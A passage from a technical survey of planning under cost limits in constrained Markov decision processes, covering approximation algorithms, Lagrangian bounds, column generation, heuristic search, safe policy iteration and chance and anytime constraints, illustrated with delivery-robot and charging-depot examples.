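Hong and Williams's method does well when Lagrange multipliers alone come close to a solution, which is common with a single limit. When several limits conflict, i2-dual-det does better. It also detects infeasible problems faster. On one infeasible problem with three blocks, it took less than a second, while Hong and Williams's method had tried 3,000 policies after 30 minutes without reaching an answer. These problems have more states than their descriptions suggest, since each combination of block positions and damage is a separate state,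 but none is close to the size of a real delivery network.

### Settling for nearly the best

Although the knapsack problem is NP-hard, it is easy to approximate, and McMahan (2024) extends the standard approximation method to CMDPs with a finite horizon. The extended method handles one limit, which may apply to the expected cost, to the total cost of every possible run, or to the running total at every step of every possible run. Its policies are deterministic but may depend on history, so the Hamiltonian cycle construction does not rule it out.

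1. Reverse the problem. For each amount v, find the lowest cost at which a policy can earn at least v. The largest v whose lowest cost is within the limit is the best return. With the parcels, earning 220 takes a weight of 50, and earning anything more takes 60.
2. Add v to the state as a demand, meaning the expected return that the agent still has to earn. In state s with demand v, the agent picks an action a and a new demand v(s′) for each possible next state, such that r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≥ v. Working backwards from the last step gives the lowest cost for every pair of state and demand.
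3. Round the demands down to a coarse grid, because the number of exact values can be exponential.
4. Choose the new demands one next state at a time, keeping a running total and rounding that down too. Trying every combination would take exponential time, and a single such choice can itself contain a knapsack problem.

The algorithm rounds only returns, so the policy stays fully within the cost limit. In a crude version for the parcels, rounding down to multiples of 60 turns their values into 60, 60 and 120. The first and third parcels then have the same total rounded value as the second and third but weigh less, so the algorithm picks them. The robot carries a weight of 40 and earns 180, which is 40 less than the best possible return.

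Rounding errors build up across the next states as well as over time. With S states and a horizon of H steps, a grid width of ε/(H(S + 1) + 1) keeps the total loss within ε. McMahan gives additive and relative versions of the guarantee. Here A is the number of actions, r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards, and p_min is the smallest transition probability.

| | Additive | Relative |
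|---|---|---|
| Return | at least the best minus ε | at least (1 − ε) times the best |
| Grid | equal steps | steps in a constant ratio |
| Assumption | r_max grows at most polynomially with problem size | no negative rewards |
| Time, up to a constant | H⁷S⁵A r_max³/ε³ | H⁷S⁵A log(r_max/(r_min p_min))³/ε³ |

McMahan notes that such assumptions are unavoidable. Without a bound on rewards, for example, one could multiply every parcel's value by a million, and finding a policy within an additive error of 1 would then solve the knapsack problem exactly.

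"The best" in the table means the best deterministic policy. For a single delivery and ε = 0.3, the additive version guarantees the robot an expected return of at least 3.7, whereas the linear program finds a randomised policy that achieves 7. The algorithm can also be slow, even though it runs in polynomial time. With 20 steps, 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1 and ε = 1, the bound on its running time is about 260 trillion operations before any constant factor, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 128. The policy also needs memory, because the agent has to keep track of the current demand. An auditor would have to check a table of states and demands, so the policy loses some of the simplicity that made determinism attractive.

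This method does not extend to chance constraints or to several limits of these kinds, where finding any feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard. McMahan (2025) handles both by giving up exact feasibility. The state includes a budget, the cost that the agent may still incur, and the algorithm rounds budgets up instead of rounding returns down. Every feasible policy remains available, so the result earns at least as much as the best of them, but it may exceed each limit by up to η. With η = 10, the robot could end up with all three parcels, earning 280 and carrying 60. For a chance constraint, the tolerance applies to both the cost and the probability, so the total cost exceeds d + η with probability at most α + η. For a single safety limit on expected cost, the 2024 method seems the better choice, because its error reduces the return instead of breaching the limit.

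Each additional limit multiplies the 2025 algorithm's time bound by H⁶S⁴/η³ and by the cube of the range of costs, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time only when the number of limits is fixed. McMahan proves that finding a policy that violates no limit by more than η is NP-hard, for any η, if the number of limits grows with the size of the problem, even if it grows only as fast as a fixed root of that size.

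## How can a guarantee be kept when the problem is too large to solve in one piece?

A cost limit ties all the states of a CMDP together, so the linear program has to include every state at once. Methods for larger problems work on one part at a time, and their users then need a way to tell how good the resulting policy is. A fixed Lagrange multiplier on cost can help because it gives an upper bound on the return of every feasible policy, although it does not make a policy feasible, as the robot example showed.

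### A bound from any price

Charge a price λᵢ ≥ 0 for each unit of cost i, and refund λᵢdᵢ, the price of the cost that the limit permits. The best return on these terms is

L(λ) = max over all policies π of [ R(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ(Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ) ].

In the Lagrangian dual function L(λ), the sum of each multiplier λᵢ times its constraint limit is the same for every policy. Computing L(λ) therefore means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − Σλᵢcᵢ and adding that sum.

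If π is feasible, every Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ is zero or negative, and subtracting λᵢ times that amount cannot lower the total. Therefore

R(π) ≤ R(π) − Σᵢ λᵢ(Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ) ≤ L(λ).

This holds for every feasible policy and every non-negative price, so L(λ) is always an upper bound on R*, though a badly chosen price makes the bound loose.

For the robot's single delivery,

L(λ) = 4 + 0.1λ + max(0, 6 − 0.2λ).

A Lagrange multiplier of 0 gives an upper bound of 10 on the return, a multiplier of 20 gives 8, 30 gives 7, and 40 gives 8 again. Suppose the robot goes fast 40% of the time. This policy earns 6.4 at a cost of 0.08, so it is feasible. However the policy was found, the multiplier of 20 proves that its optimality gap is at most 1.6, and the multiplier of 30 proves that the gap is at most 0.6.

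The value used for L(λ) must be at least the true maximum of the MDP with λ-penalized rewards. If a solver stops slightly below that maximum, its result may be too low to be a valid upper bound, which is why exact checks of dual solutions exist.

### Why the best bound is exact

With one limit, each deterministic policy contributes a straight line to the picture, R(π) + λ(d − C(π)). L(λ) is the height of the highest line at λ. The lines of infeasible policies fall as the price rises, and the lines of policies that stay below the limit climb. Unless the minimum of L is at λ = 0 or on a flat line, it lies where a falling line crosses a climbing one. (In those two cases a single policy attains the bound.)

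At the crossing, both policies attain L(λ*), where λ* is the multiplier that minimises L. Mixing them so that the expected cost is exactly d makes the penalty term zero, so the mix has return L(λ*). The mix is feasible and no feasible policy can have a higher return, so it is optimal. For the robot, the fast route's line is 10 − 0.1λ and the safe route's is 4 + 0.1λ. They cross at λ = 30, where both equal 7, and the optimal mix chooses each route with probability 1/2.

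With several limits, the same conclusion follows from linear programming. Minimising L over all non-negative Lagrange multipliers is the dual of the linear program for occupancies, and the two have the same optimal value whenever the CMDP is feasible. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) also proves a converse. If an optimal policy is a mix of deterministic policies, each of them must be best under the optimal multipliers, so a planner can ignore all other policies.

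*Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, 2019) describes the optimal price as the gain in return from one more unit of the resource. Raising the robot's crash limit from 0.1 to 0.11 would raise its best return by 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. Someone who has to defend the limit can use this figure to explain how much return it gives up.

The proof doesn't hold for deterministic policies because it relies on mixing policies. At the right price, 30, the fast and safe routes are tied for best, so an MDP solver may return either the fast route, which breaks the limit, or the safe route, which earns 4. In general, a feasible policy that is best at prices λ falls short of R* by at most Σλᵢ(dᵢ − Cᵢ(π)), the unused part of each limit multiplied by its price and summed. For the safe route this is 30 × 0.1 = 3, which equals its actual gap. The best feasible deterministic policy may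 also fail to be best at any price, as happened with the second and third parcels.

If Hong and Williams's search through the deterministic policies has to stop early, it can still bound how far its best feasible policy is from the deterministic optimum. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) points out that, at any point in such a search, the optimum lies between the Lagrangian value reached and the value of the best feasible policy found so far.

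### Building a policy out of priced policies

Column generation keeps a list of policies and finds the right mix of them together with the right Lagrange multipliers for the constraints. Yost and Washburn proposed it in 2000 for problems with hidden states, and de Nijs and colleagues describe the version for fully observed ones.

1. Put at least one feasible policy on the list. With a single limit, the policy with the lowest expected cost will do.
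2. Solve the master program, a small linear program that finds the best feasible mix of the policies on the list. It needs only each policy's return and costs, and it also produces a price for each limit.
3. Solve the MDP at those prices.
4. If the resulting policy has a higher priced return than the policies in the mix, add it to the list and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the robot has the third route again, which earns 7.5 and crashes with probability 0.1.

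| Round | Policies on the list | Best mix and its return | Price | Best policy at that price | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe, 4 | 0 | fast | 10 |
| 2 | safe, fast | half and half, 7 | 30 | third route | 7.5 |
| 3 | safe, fast, third route | third route, 7.5 | 25 to 35 | nothing better | 7.5 |

In round 3, the return of the mix equals the dual bound, which proves that the mix is optimal among all policies, including those never on the list.

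A planner that stops early still has a feasible mix and a dual bound. The policies in the mix all have the same priced return, and the mix falls short of the optimum by at most the amount by which the new policy's priced return exceeds theirs. In round 2, the coin-tossing robot has a priced return of 4 and the third route has 7.5 − 3 = 4.5, so the coin toss is at most 0.5 short of optimal. The dual bound can get worse from one round to the next, so the planner should keep the lowest one. The pseudocode from de Nijs and colleagues stops when the prices no longer change. Comparing the mix's return with the dual bound seems more useful, because it bounds the gap in every round.

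The procedure always ends, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each round adds a new one. De Nijs and colleagues say it has the same worst-case complexity as the linear program, but that doesn't follow from this argument, since the number of deterministic policies is exponential in the number of states. They expect the procedure to be much faster in practice, because dynamic programming can solve the priced MDP one time step at a time.

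The result is a mixture policy. If a single policy is required, the planner can average the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture and normalise, which gives a policy with the same expected return and costs.

### Many agents and one shared limit

Column generation helps most when several agents share a resource but don't otherwise affect one another. For the five robots with ten billion joint positions, the priced problem splits into five MDPs with 100 states each if the robots' movements and earnings are independent and only a limit on total expected crashes connects them. The robots can then plan in parallel, all using the same price per crash. The master program picks a mix of policies for each robot so that total expected crashes stay within the limit.

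The robots can ignore each other's positions without reducing the expected return they can achieve. Return and cost are sums over robots, and each robot's flow equations hold regardless of what information influences its choices. Separate policies can therefore match the expected totals of any joint policy. This argument works only for limits on expected cost. Under a hard limit, knowing how much the others have already used can help.

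Few of the robots need to randomise. With N agents and K limits, the counting argument that bounds the number of extra actions also shows that some optimal solution of the master program uses at most N + K policies. Each agent needs at least one policy, so at most K agents need more than one. If a thousand robots share one limit, 999 of them can follow a deterministic policy.

De Nijs tested the method on an advertising problem with 1,000 potential customers, each with 15 states and 5 actions, over 50 steps. One budget covered all the advertisements. The full linear program would have 3.75 million variables, and de Nijs calls it intractable. Column generation with pruning took less than a second. But the budget held only on average, and about half of the simulated runs exceeded it.

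### Exploring only the states that matter

Column generation does not help when a single agent has an enormous state space, because step 3 still has to solve an MDP that includes every state. Heuristic search avoids this by leaving most states out. Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues (2016) introduced i-dual in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, and they believe it was the first heuristic search algorithm for problems with cost limits. It applies to agents that must reach a goal at the lowest expected primary cost while keeping secondary costs within limits.

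Like Schmalz and Trevizan's i2-dual-det, i-dual grows its program by exploring only the states that the current policy reaches. Unexplored states again serve as temporary goals, and reaching one adds an estimate of each remaining cost. I-dual solves an ordinary linear program, so its policy may randomise.

Any policy that i-dual returns is feasible, whatever the estimates are, because it never visits a temporary goal and so its costs include no estimates. As with i2-dual-det, optimality requires admissible estimates, meaning that none exceeds the true minimum remaining cost. If the estimates are admissible, every program solved along the way gives a valid bound on the optimum, but the algorithm has no complete policy until it stops.

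Overestimating the primary cost can lead to a worse policy, but i-dual still finds a feasible one if one exists. Overestimating a secondary cost is more serious. Suppose the only usable street leads to 0.05 expected crashes, but the estimate is 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, i-dual would reject the street and might report that no feasible policy exists.

Admissible estimates are easy to get. One can drop all the limits and find the lowest possible value of each cost separately, or use any lower bound on that value that is faster to compute. Trevizan and colleagues compared i-dual with the full linear program, allowing 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. The table shows averages for a version with admissible estimates. Each row covers 30 runs, all successful unless otherwise noted.

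| Problem | States in the full program | Time | States that i-dual explored | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking 5 explosive blocks | 342,650 | 849 s | 3,466 | 10 s |
| Search and rescue on a 4 × 4 grid | 102,928 | 623 s | 4,129 | 220 s |
| Two lifts, 3 passengers | 117,819 | 375 s | 9,240 | 682 s (13 of 30 solved) |
| One lift, 4 passengers | 5,317 | 2 s | 1,255 | 92 s |

In the blocks problem, i-dual explored 1% of the states and was almost 90 times faster. In the lift problems it also explored far fewer states but was slower. With one lift, it spent 95% of its time computing estimates. The search is wasted effort when the state space is small enough to write down in full easily.

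Giving up optimality makes it possible to solve much larger problems. In lift problems with about 800,000 reachable states, a version with an inadmissible estimate of the primary cost explored about 5,000 states on average. This version assumed that the remaining secondary costs were zero, so it could not wrongly rule out a feasible policy, but it solved only 9 of the 30 problems within the time limit.

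Schmalz and Trevizan's 2025 algorithm, CARL, combines heuristic search with penalties that replace the limits. It solves a series of these penalized problems, for which faster search algorithms exist. To adjust a penalty, it takes one value that is too low and one that is too high, finds where the corresponding lines cross, and tries the penalty at that point next. For the robot, starting penalties of 0 and 100 lead straight to 30. Each new problem starts from the previous one's values, because a small change in penalty often leaves the best policy unchanged. At the final penalties, CARL collects all the actions that tie for best and solves a system of linear equations and inequalities to find the right mix.

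With several constraints, adjusting one Lagrange multiplier at a time can get stuck before reaching the best bound. CARL can detect this because the extracted policy then has a higher cost than the dual bound. It then switches to a slower method that adjusts all the multipliers together.

Schmalz and Trevizan report that CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, whereas the best earlier methods solved 808. Where every method solved every instance, CARL was on average ten times faster than the strongest competitor. CARL stops updating its values when the changes fall below a tolerance, and its policy becomes optimal as that tolerance goes to zero. For any fixed tolerance, however, there are contrived problems where the policy is arbitrarily bad, so the stopping rule doesn't bound how far the policy is from optimal.

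### Staying feasible at every step

Column generation and CARL both compute infeasible policies along the way, such as always going fast. This does no harm unless the agent has to use these intermediate policies, or a planner that runs out of time returns the last policy it computed.

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose safe policy iteration, which keeps every policy feasible. Control theorists use Lyapunov functions to track a quantity, such as energy, that a system steadily loses. Here the quantity is a budget B(s), the expected cost that the agent is still allowed to incur from state s. The method needs a feasible policy to start from and assumes that every run ends after a bounded expected number of steps.

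1. Compute the current policy's expected cost from each state onward.
2. Turn the unused part of the limit into an allowance for each visit to a state. B(s) is the expected remaining cost plus the expected remaining allowances under the current policy. In the starting state, B is at most d.
3. In each state, choose the action probabilities with the best expected return, valuing later states by the current policy. The choice must satisfy: expected cost now + expected B of the next state ≤ B(s).
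4. Repeat with the new policy.

Adding up the inequality in step 3 over a whole run shows that the new policy's expected cost from the start state is at most the value of B at that state, and so at most d. The return never falls, because the current policy satisfies the inequality and remains available. Each state has its own small linear program with one variable per action, so no program has to cover all the states.

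In exchange, the method may achieve less than R*. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries per run and carries on after a crash, and the limit of 0.1 covers both deliveries. The safe route earns 4 each time. The fast route earns 10 on the first delivery but only 5 on the second, and has a crash probability of 0.2 each time. The robot should use the entire limit on the first delivery, going fast with probability 0.5, and take the safe route on the second, for an expected total of 7 + 4 = 11.

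If safe policy iteration starts from the safe route and divides the allowance equally, each delivery gets 0.05. The robot then goes fast with probability 0.25 on each delivery and earns 5.5 + 4.25 = 9.75. This uses up the limit, so the next round has no allowance to distribute. To earn more, the robot would have to go fast less often on the second delivery and more often on the first. But step 3 treats each state separately, and going safe more often on the second delivery only loses reward in that state, so the method stays at 9.75. A Lagrange multiplier of 30 gives a dual bound of 11, so combining the two methods would reveal the gap of 1.25 between the bound and the method's reward.

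Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable budget permits an optimal policy if the starting policy is close enough to one. They acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify, because it involves the distance to an unknown policy, and that their practical algorithms have no optimality guarantee. One version gives the entire allowance to the state that the current policy visits least, because this maximizes the sum of the allowances. However, extra cost might increase return more in another state.

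Chow and colleagues tested the method on a 25 × 25 grid, where a vehicle had to reach a destination and could hit at most five obstacles on average. Safe policy iteration was feasible and performed well at every obstacle density they tried. Four other, more conservative methods were also feasible but hardly improved on the starting policy. A method based on Lagrange multipliers came close to the optimum in most settings but began to break the limit as obstacles became denser, which they attribute to numerical problems.

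For this grid, with 625 states and 4 actions, their complexity bound for the linear program equals that of about 2,500 rounds of safe policy iteration, ignoring constant factors. They expect safe policy iteration to need far fewer rounds in practice, though their worst-case bound on the number of rounds is above 2,500.

### When a neural network replaces the exact values

When states are camera images or continuous positions, there are too many to store a value for each in a table. Planners instead approximate the values with a function, usually a neural network, and each method loses a different part of its guarantee as a result.

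The dual bound is the most fragile. It requires the maximum priced return, but a learned policy shows only that some return is achievable. Suppose a learner is given the robot's original problem at a price of 20 and doesn't find that the fast route is better. Adding the refund of 2 to the safe route's priced return of 4 gives a "bound" of 6. This is below R*, which is 7, so a robot that earns 6 would wrongly appear optimal.

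Column generation also loses its proof of optimality when it uses an approximate solver, because the solver may miss a policy that would improve the mix. The mix is still feasible if the costs of the listed policies are evaluated exactly. Evaluating a policy is much easier than finding the best one, but for a very large model it usually relies on simulated runs, and feasibility then holds only with some confidence. In i-dual, a learned estimate of remaining cost may cause the algorithm to miss the optimal policy or overlook feasible ones, but it cannot make the returned policy infeasible, because the linear program still accounts exactly for every state that the policy visits.

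Safe policy iteration loses its guarantee of feasibility, because the budgets that keep the policy within the limit are now estimates. If the inequality in step 3 fails by up to 0.01 in every state, the expected cost can exceed the budget by 0.01 for each expected step. Over 200 expected steps, that allows 2 expected collisions above the limit of 5. An error in the starting state's budget adds to this.

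Chow and colleagues therefore claim safety for their neural-network versions only if the approximation errors are low. In their experiments on the grid, with either the vehicle's position or an image of the map as input, the learners started from random policies, and once they found a safe policy, all their later policies were safe too. This is encouraging, but it was observed on only one family of small problems, whereas the same property has been proved for exact values.

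## Does a limit on expected cost keep each single run safe?

A limit on expected cost does not keep every run safe. A policy can meet an expected limit of 50 units of some resource and still exceed 50 in 99 runs out of 100. If it uses 50.5 units in each of those runs and none in the remaining one, it averages 49.995 units.

Policies that lopsided are probably rare, but ordinary chance can also push a single run over the limit. Suppose a depot has 50 charging bays and 100 robots, each of which needs a bay on any given evening with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Expected demand is 50, so a planner that limits expected demand to 50 lets every robot charge whenever it needs to. More than 50 robots then need a bay on 46% of evenings. The owner may prefer a chance constraint, under which demand exceeds the number of bays on at most 5% of evenings, or a hard constraint, under which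 it never does.

### Lowering the limit

The simplest remedy is to keep the expected-cost planner but give it a lower limit, chosen so that a single run is unlikely to exceed the real one. The guarantee follows from an inequality that uses the expected cost to bound the probability of exceeding the real limit.

Markov's inequality assumes only that use is never negative. Write X for total use and L for the capacity. The runs with X > L contribute at least L · P(X > L) to the average, so

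P(X > L) ≤ E[X] / L.

With L = 50, the right side is at most 0.05 only if expected use is at most 2.5. That would allow only five of the robots to use the depot, too few to fill its 50 bays. The limit on expected use is this low because the inequality also covers robots that act in unison. If 51 robots all charged on the same 5% of evenings, expected use would be only 2.55, yet the bays would run out on each of those evenings.

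Hoeffding's inequality makes use of independence. If agent i uses between 0 and mᵢ units, independently of the others, then

P(X ≥ E[X] + t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ mᵢ²).

Setting the right side equal to α gives a safety margin of t = √(½ ln(1/α) Σ mᵢ²). For 100 robots with mᵢ = 1 and α = 0.05, the margin is 12.2, so expected use can be at most 37.8.

That is still cautious, because the inequality has to hold for every distribution of use between 0 and mᵢ. If 75 robots have access to the depot, expected use is 37.5 and the bays run out on about 0.1% of evenings. Based on an exact calculation, this depot could admit 85 robots, with expected use of 42.5 and a 4% chance of running out.

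The margin grows with the square root of the number of agents, so large fleets give up a smaller share of their capacity. With 10,000 robots and 5,000 bays, the margin is 122, or 2.4% of capacity instead of 24%. With four robots and two bays, it is 2.4, which exceeds the capacity, so the bound permits no charging. The bound also depends on the robots needing to charge independently of one another. If cold evenings drain all the batteries together, the 75 robots with access may all arrive on the same evenings and overfill the depot each time.

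De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, subtract a Hoeffding margin from each limit before planning with either the full linear program or column generation. The agents can then act without communicating. The published formula needs a correction because it adds up the agents' maximum uses mᵢ instead of their squares. The bound still holds if no agent can use more than one unit. But if each of the 100 robots draws either 0 or 10 units of power and the capacity is 500, the formula allows an expected total use of 461, while Hoeffding's inequality allows only 378. Identical robots with an expected total of 461 would exceed the capacity in about 19% of runs instead of the 5% allowed.

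The guarantee also applies to each constraint separately. A power grid with a limit for every hour of the day has 24 constraints. If each one fails with probability up to 0.05, the chance that at least one fails could be far higher. To keep that chance at or below 0.05, the planner can divide α by 24. For 100 agents and a capacity of 50, this lowers the permitted expected use from 37.8 to 32.4.

### Relaxing the limit by simulation

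Because Hoeffding's margin is often much larger than necessary, de Nijs and colleagues also propose an adaptive version:

1. Start from the Hoeffding limit and compute a policy for each agent.
2. Simulate the policies many times and record total use.
3. Estimate how much higher the limit could be before a fraction α of the runs would break the real one.
4. Raise the limit part of the way and plan again, until the simulated violation rate reaches α.

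They tested both versions against planners that assign resources to agents in advance. In an artificial lottery problem, one agent on average reaches a winning state, and only one prize is available. If 100 agents each win with probability 0.01, two or more of them win in 26% of runs, so limiting the expected number of prizes to one offers little protection. Hoeffding's margin exceeds the capacity of 1 for any number of agents, and the policies based on it earned little. As the number of agents grew, the adaptive version kept a roughly constant share of the unprotected policy's return, and its violation rate remained stable.

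In a more realistic problem, heating devices shared a power supply, with 24 states per device and a limit for each of 24 hours. Hoeffding's margin was less wasteful in this problem, but violations were still about ten times rarer than α allowed. The adaptive version achieved a higher return even though its α was 0.005 instead of 0.05. In a maze where rovers share tools, it achieved about the same return as the unprotected policy once there were enough rovers, with a hundredth of the violations. It also made overspending much rarer in the advertising problem with 1,000 customers, with only slightly lower return.

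These results are good, but the proof no longer covers the adaptive version. A simulated violation rate of exactly α is about as likely to come from a true rate slightly above α as from one slightly below, and de Nijs and colleagues give no confidence level for it. Raising the limit also changes the policies, so the estimate in step 3 describes policies that the agents will no longer follow. The experimenters had to tune the step size to the problem, using smaller steps for fewer agents. The procedure never lowers a limit, so it can't correct one that it has raised too far. Running new simulations of the final policies would fix much of this. With about 15,000 runs, the true rate is at most 0.01 above the measured one with 95% confidence, provided the simulator is accurate.

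### Putting the running total into the state

A planner can also impose a chance constraint directly. Dolgov and Durfee, in *Approximating Optimal Policies for Agents with Limited Execution Resources*, limited the probability of overusing resources in this way, at some loss of reward. For a single agent, there is an exact construction. Replace each state s by a pair (s, c), where c is the cost so far, and charge a new cost of 1 at the end of the run if c exceeds the limit. The expected value of this new cost is

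1 × P(c > L) + 0 × P(c ≤ L) = P(c > L),

so the chance constraint has become an ordinary limit of α on an expected cost. The linear program then finds an optimal policy, which may consult the running total and may randomise.

This exact method can require a very large number of pairs of state and accumulated cost. An agent with 1,000 states and a limit of 200 whole units needs the totals 0 to 200 and one more entry for "over the limit", which makes 202,000 pairs. A second limit of the same kind raises the number to about 41 million. If costs are arbitrary real numbers, the number of possible totals can double at every step and pass a million after 20 steps. The method also works poorly for limits shared between agents. Whether 100 robots together exceed a capacity is not a sum of separate contributions, so the problem no longer splits into one small MDP per robot.

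Some safety requirements need much less memory. A joint chance constraint requires the whole run to be free of failures with probability at least 1 − α. A yes-or-no flag records whether a failure has already occurred, so the number of states only doubles.

Adding the flag can make the optimal policy take more risks after a first crash. Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 deliveries per run, continues after any crash, and must keep at least 90% of runs free of crashes. The optimal policy goes fast on the first delivery with probability 0.5. If the robot crashes, the run already counts as a failure and further crashes don't affect the constraint, so it goes fast on all 99 remaining deliveries. Otherwise it goes the safe way from then on. Exactly 10% of runs contain a crash, which meets the constraint, but those runs average about 21 crashes each. The policy earns 462.4 with 2.08 expected crashes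 per run, whereas a limit of 0.1 expected crashes permits a return of only 403.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, study the same effect when the objective is to minimise a cost such as battery use. A robot that must reach a target in 60% of runs can save energy by hardly moving in the other 40%. They argue that a crashed aircraft's battery use does not matter, and propose minimising the cost of successful runs only.

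The method gives each run a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies both the run's cost and its contribution to the safety requirement by that weight. The weighted probability of a safe run must be at least 1 − α. Failed runs get a weight of 0, so the planner no longer benefits from failing at low cost. Safe runs with high costs can also get a weight of 0, because if every safe run counted, the planner could lower the average cost by turning those runs into crashes.

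The weight depends on the run's history only through the flag and the accumulated cost. Adding both to the state, along with a final decision about whether to count the run, makes the problem a CMDP again. Schmid and colleagues prove that the optimal policies of this CMDP are optimal for the original problem. Runs with a weight of 0 have no effect, so several policies can tie, and a second optimisation can pick the safest of them.

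In the experiments, a simulated vehicle had 15 steps to reach a target among obstacles, and its cost was the sum of its speeds. The table compares average costs at a required success rate of 60%.

| Environment | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new | Successful runs, standard | Successful runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
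| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

Most failed runs under the standard formulation ended near the starting point. With the new formulation, runs failed because of risky manoeuvres close to obstacles, and the same manoeuvres lowered the cost of the successful runs.

Tracking the accumulated cost increased the number of grid cells 225-fold, from 2,500 to 562,500, and solving the problem for a fixed Lagrange multiplier took 80 to 110 seconds. Reinforcement learning on the same problems took 91 to 132 minutes, and its successful runs had higher costs in three of the four environments.

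Schmid and colleagues prove a bound on the error from replacing continuous positions with a grid. The true probability of success can be lower than the computed one by at most about N · h · V · Δ, where N is the number of steps, h measures how sharply the transition density changes with position, V is the area of the safe region and Δ is the diameter of a cell. Raising the safety requirement on the grid by that amount can compensate for the error. But for the grid in the experiments, a rough calculation puts the bound in the thousands, and a bound on a probability is useless above 1. The evidence that these policies reach the target in 60% of runs therefore comes from 1,000 simulated runs per environment.

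### Allocating resources in advance

With α = 0, the limit must hold in every possible run, which may be impossible. For example, the vehicle's position noise follows a normal distribution, which has no largest value, so every movement has a small chance of ending in an obstacle. Hard limits suit quantities with a known maximum, such as fuel, money or equipment.

For a team, the simplest way to enforce a hard limit is to divide the resource before the run begins. If the depot reserves its 50 bays for 50 of the robots, it can never run out. But each of those robots needs its bay only half the time, so on average just 25 robots charge. In their survey, de Nijs and colleagues attribute this waste to committing the resources before any of the uncertainty has resolved. A dispatcher who assigned bays as robots needed them would also never exceed 50, but would charge 48 robots on average. That requires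 reliable communication, which robots in a rescue mission or a power cut may lack. Where agents can communicate, the method in *Risk-Aware Conditional Replanning for Globally Constrained Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (de Nijs and Stuckey, 2020) saves computation by replanning only when the risk of a violation becomes too high.

Finding the best division is hard because the value of a resource to an agent depends on the policy the agent would follow with it. Wu and Durfee (2014), in *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments*, choose the allocation and the policies together in one mixed-integer program. It resembles Dolgov and Durfee's program for deterministic policies, but the switches stand for resources instead of actions. An agent can use an action only if the switches for the required resources are on, and the total weight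 it carries must stay within its capacity. What the agent carries does not depend on chance, so the limit holds in every run.

In a small example from Wu and Durfee, an agent moves through six states, and five actions each require a different tool. With all five tools, the best expected return is 174.65. If the agent can carry only one, the return drops to 65.02. The agent can avoid some of this loss by exchanging tools along the way, so the program can also choose where to put toolboxes. If every state had one, the one-tool limit would no longer restrict this agent. Wu and Durfee prove that the general problem is NP-complete.

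Agrawal, Varakantham and Yeoh (2016), in *Scalable greedy algorithms for task/resource constrained multi-agent stochastic planning*, give up exact optimality for speed. As in column generation, a Lagrange multiplier on the shared resources lets each agent plan alone and gives an upper bound on the return. A greedy procedure then allocates the actual resources, and the return of this feasible allocation is a lower bound. The gap between the bounds is a posterior guarantee, whose size is known only after the algorithm has run. The gap may not shrink to zero, because resources come in whole units.

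Even a gap of zero would prove only that the allocation is the best fixed one. In the lottery problem, any fixed allocation determines the winning agent in advance, so its return relative to the expected-limit policy falls as 1/n with n agents. The mixed-integer program and the greedy method were also slow in the 2017 experiments by de Nijs and colleagues. Both took more than an hour on the heating problem with only four agents, although they did better on the maze. *Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) puts the limit of exact methods for such problems at a few dozen agents.

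### Limits that hold at every moment

If refuelling counts as a negative cost, a car's total fuel cost for a journey can be within budget even though the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) therefore studies anytime constraints, which require the running total to stay within the budget at every step of every possible run.

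An agent under such a constraint has to track how much of its budget it has used. For example, a robot might have one unit of battery and two jobs. The first job uses 0 or 1 unit with equal probability, and the second always uses 1 unit and gives a reward of 100. Under a policy that ignores the battery level, the robot can never accept the second job, because the battery might be empty. If the policy takes the battery level into account, the robot can accept the job half the time, for an average reward of 50. The reward for the second job could be any amount, so the loss from ignoring the battery level has no upper limit.

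McMahan and Zhu's augmented policies choose an action based on the current state and the running total of cost. To compute one, the planner works forward from the starting state with a total of 0 and lists every pair of state and total that the agent could reach without risking going over budget. For each pair, it keeps only the actions whose worst possible cost still fits the budget. Some pairs may be dead ends, where no action fits, and the planner excludes those when it works backwards to find the best policy. The remaining pairs and actions form an MDP without constraints.

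The optimal augmented policy is deterministic. If a randomised policy never breaks the budget, every action it might choose is safe, so always choosing the best of them is also safe and gives at least as high a return. Ruling out randomisation therefore doesn't reduce the return under a hard constraint, although it can under a constraint on expected cost or on the probability of a violation.

Planning time depends on the number of distinct total costs, which McMahan and Zhu call the cost diversity D. With H steps, S states, A actions and n possible costs per action, the time is proportional to H S² A n D. If costs are whole numbers of moderate size, D stays small. In the worst case D is exponential in H, and exponential time seems unavoidable there, because the knapsack problem is a special case and the problem is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. With two or more limits, finding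 any feasible policy is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of the best return while meeting every limit.

Under a hard limit, the best return can also jump when the budget changes slightly. In the earlier example with three parcels, lowering the weight limit from 50 to 49.9 reduces the best return from 220 to 180, while the randomised policy under an expected limit loses only 0.4. This is why linear programming does not apply to hard limits.

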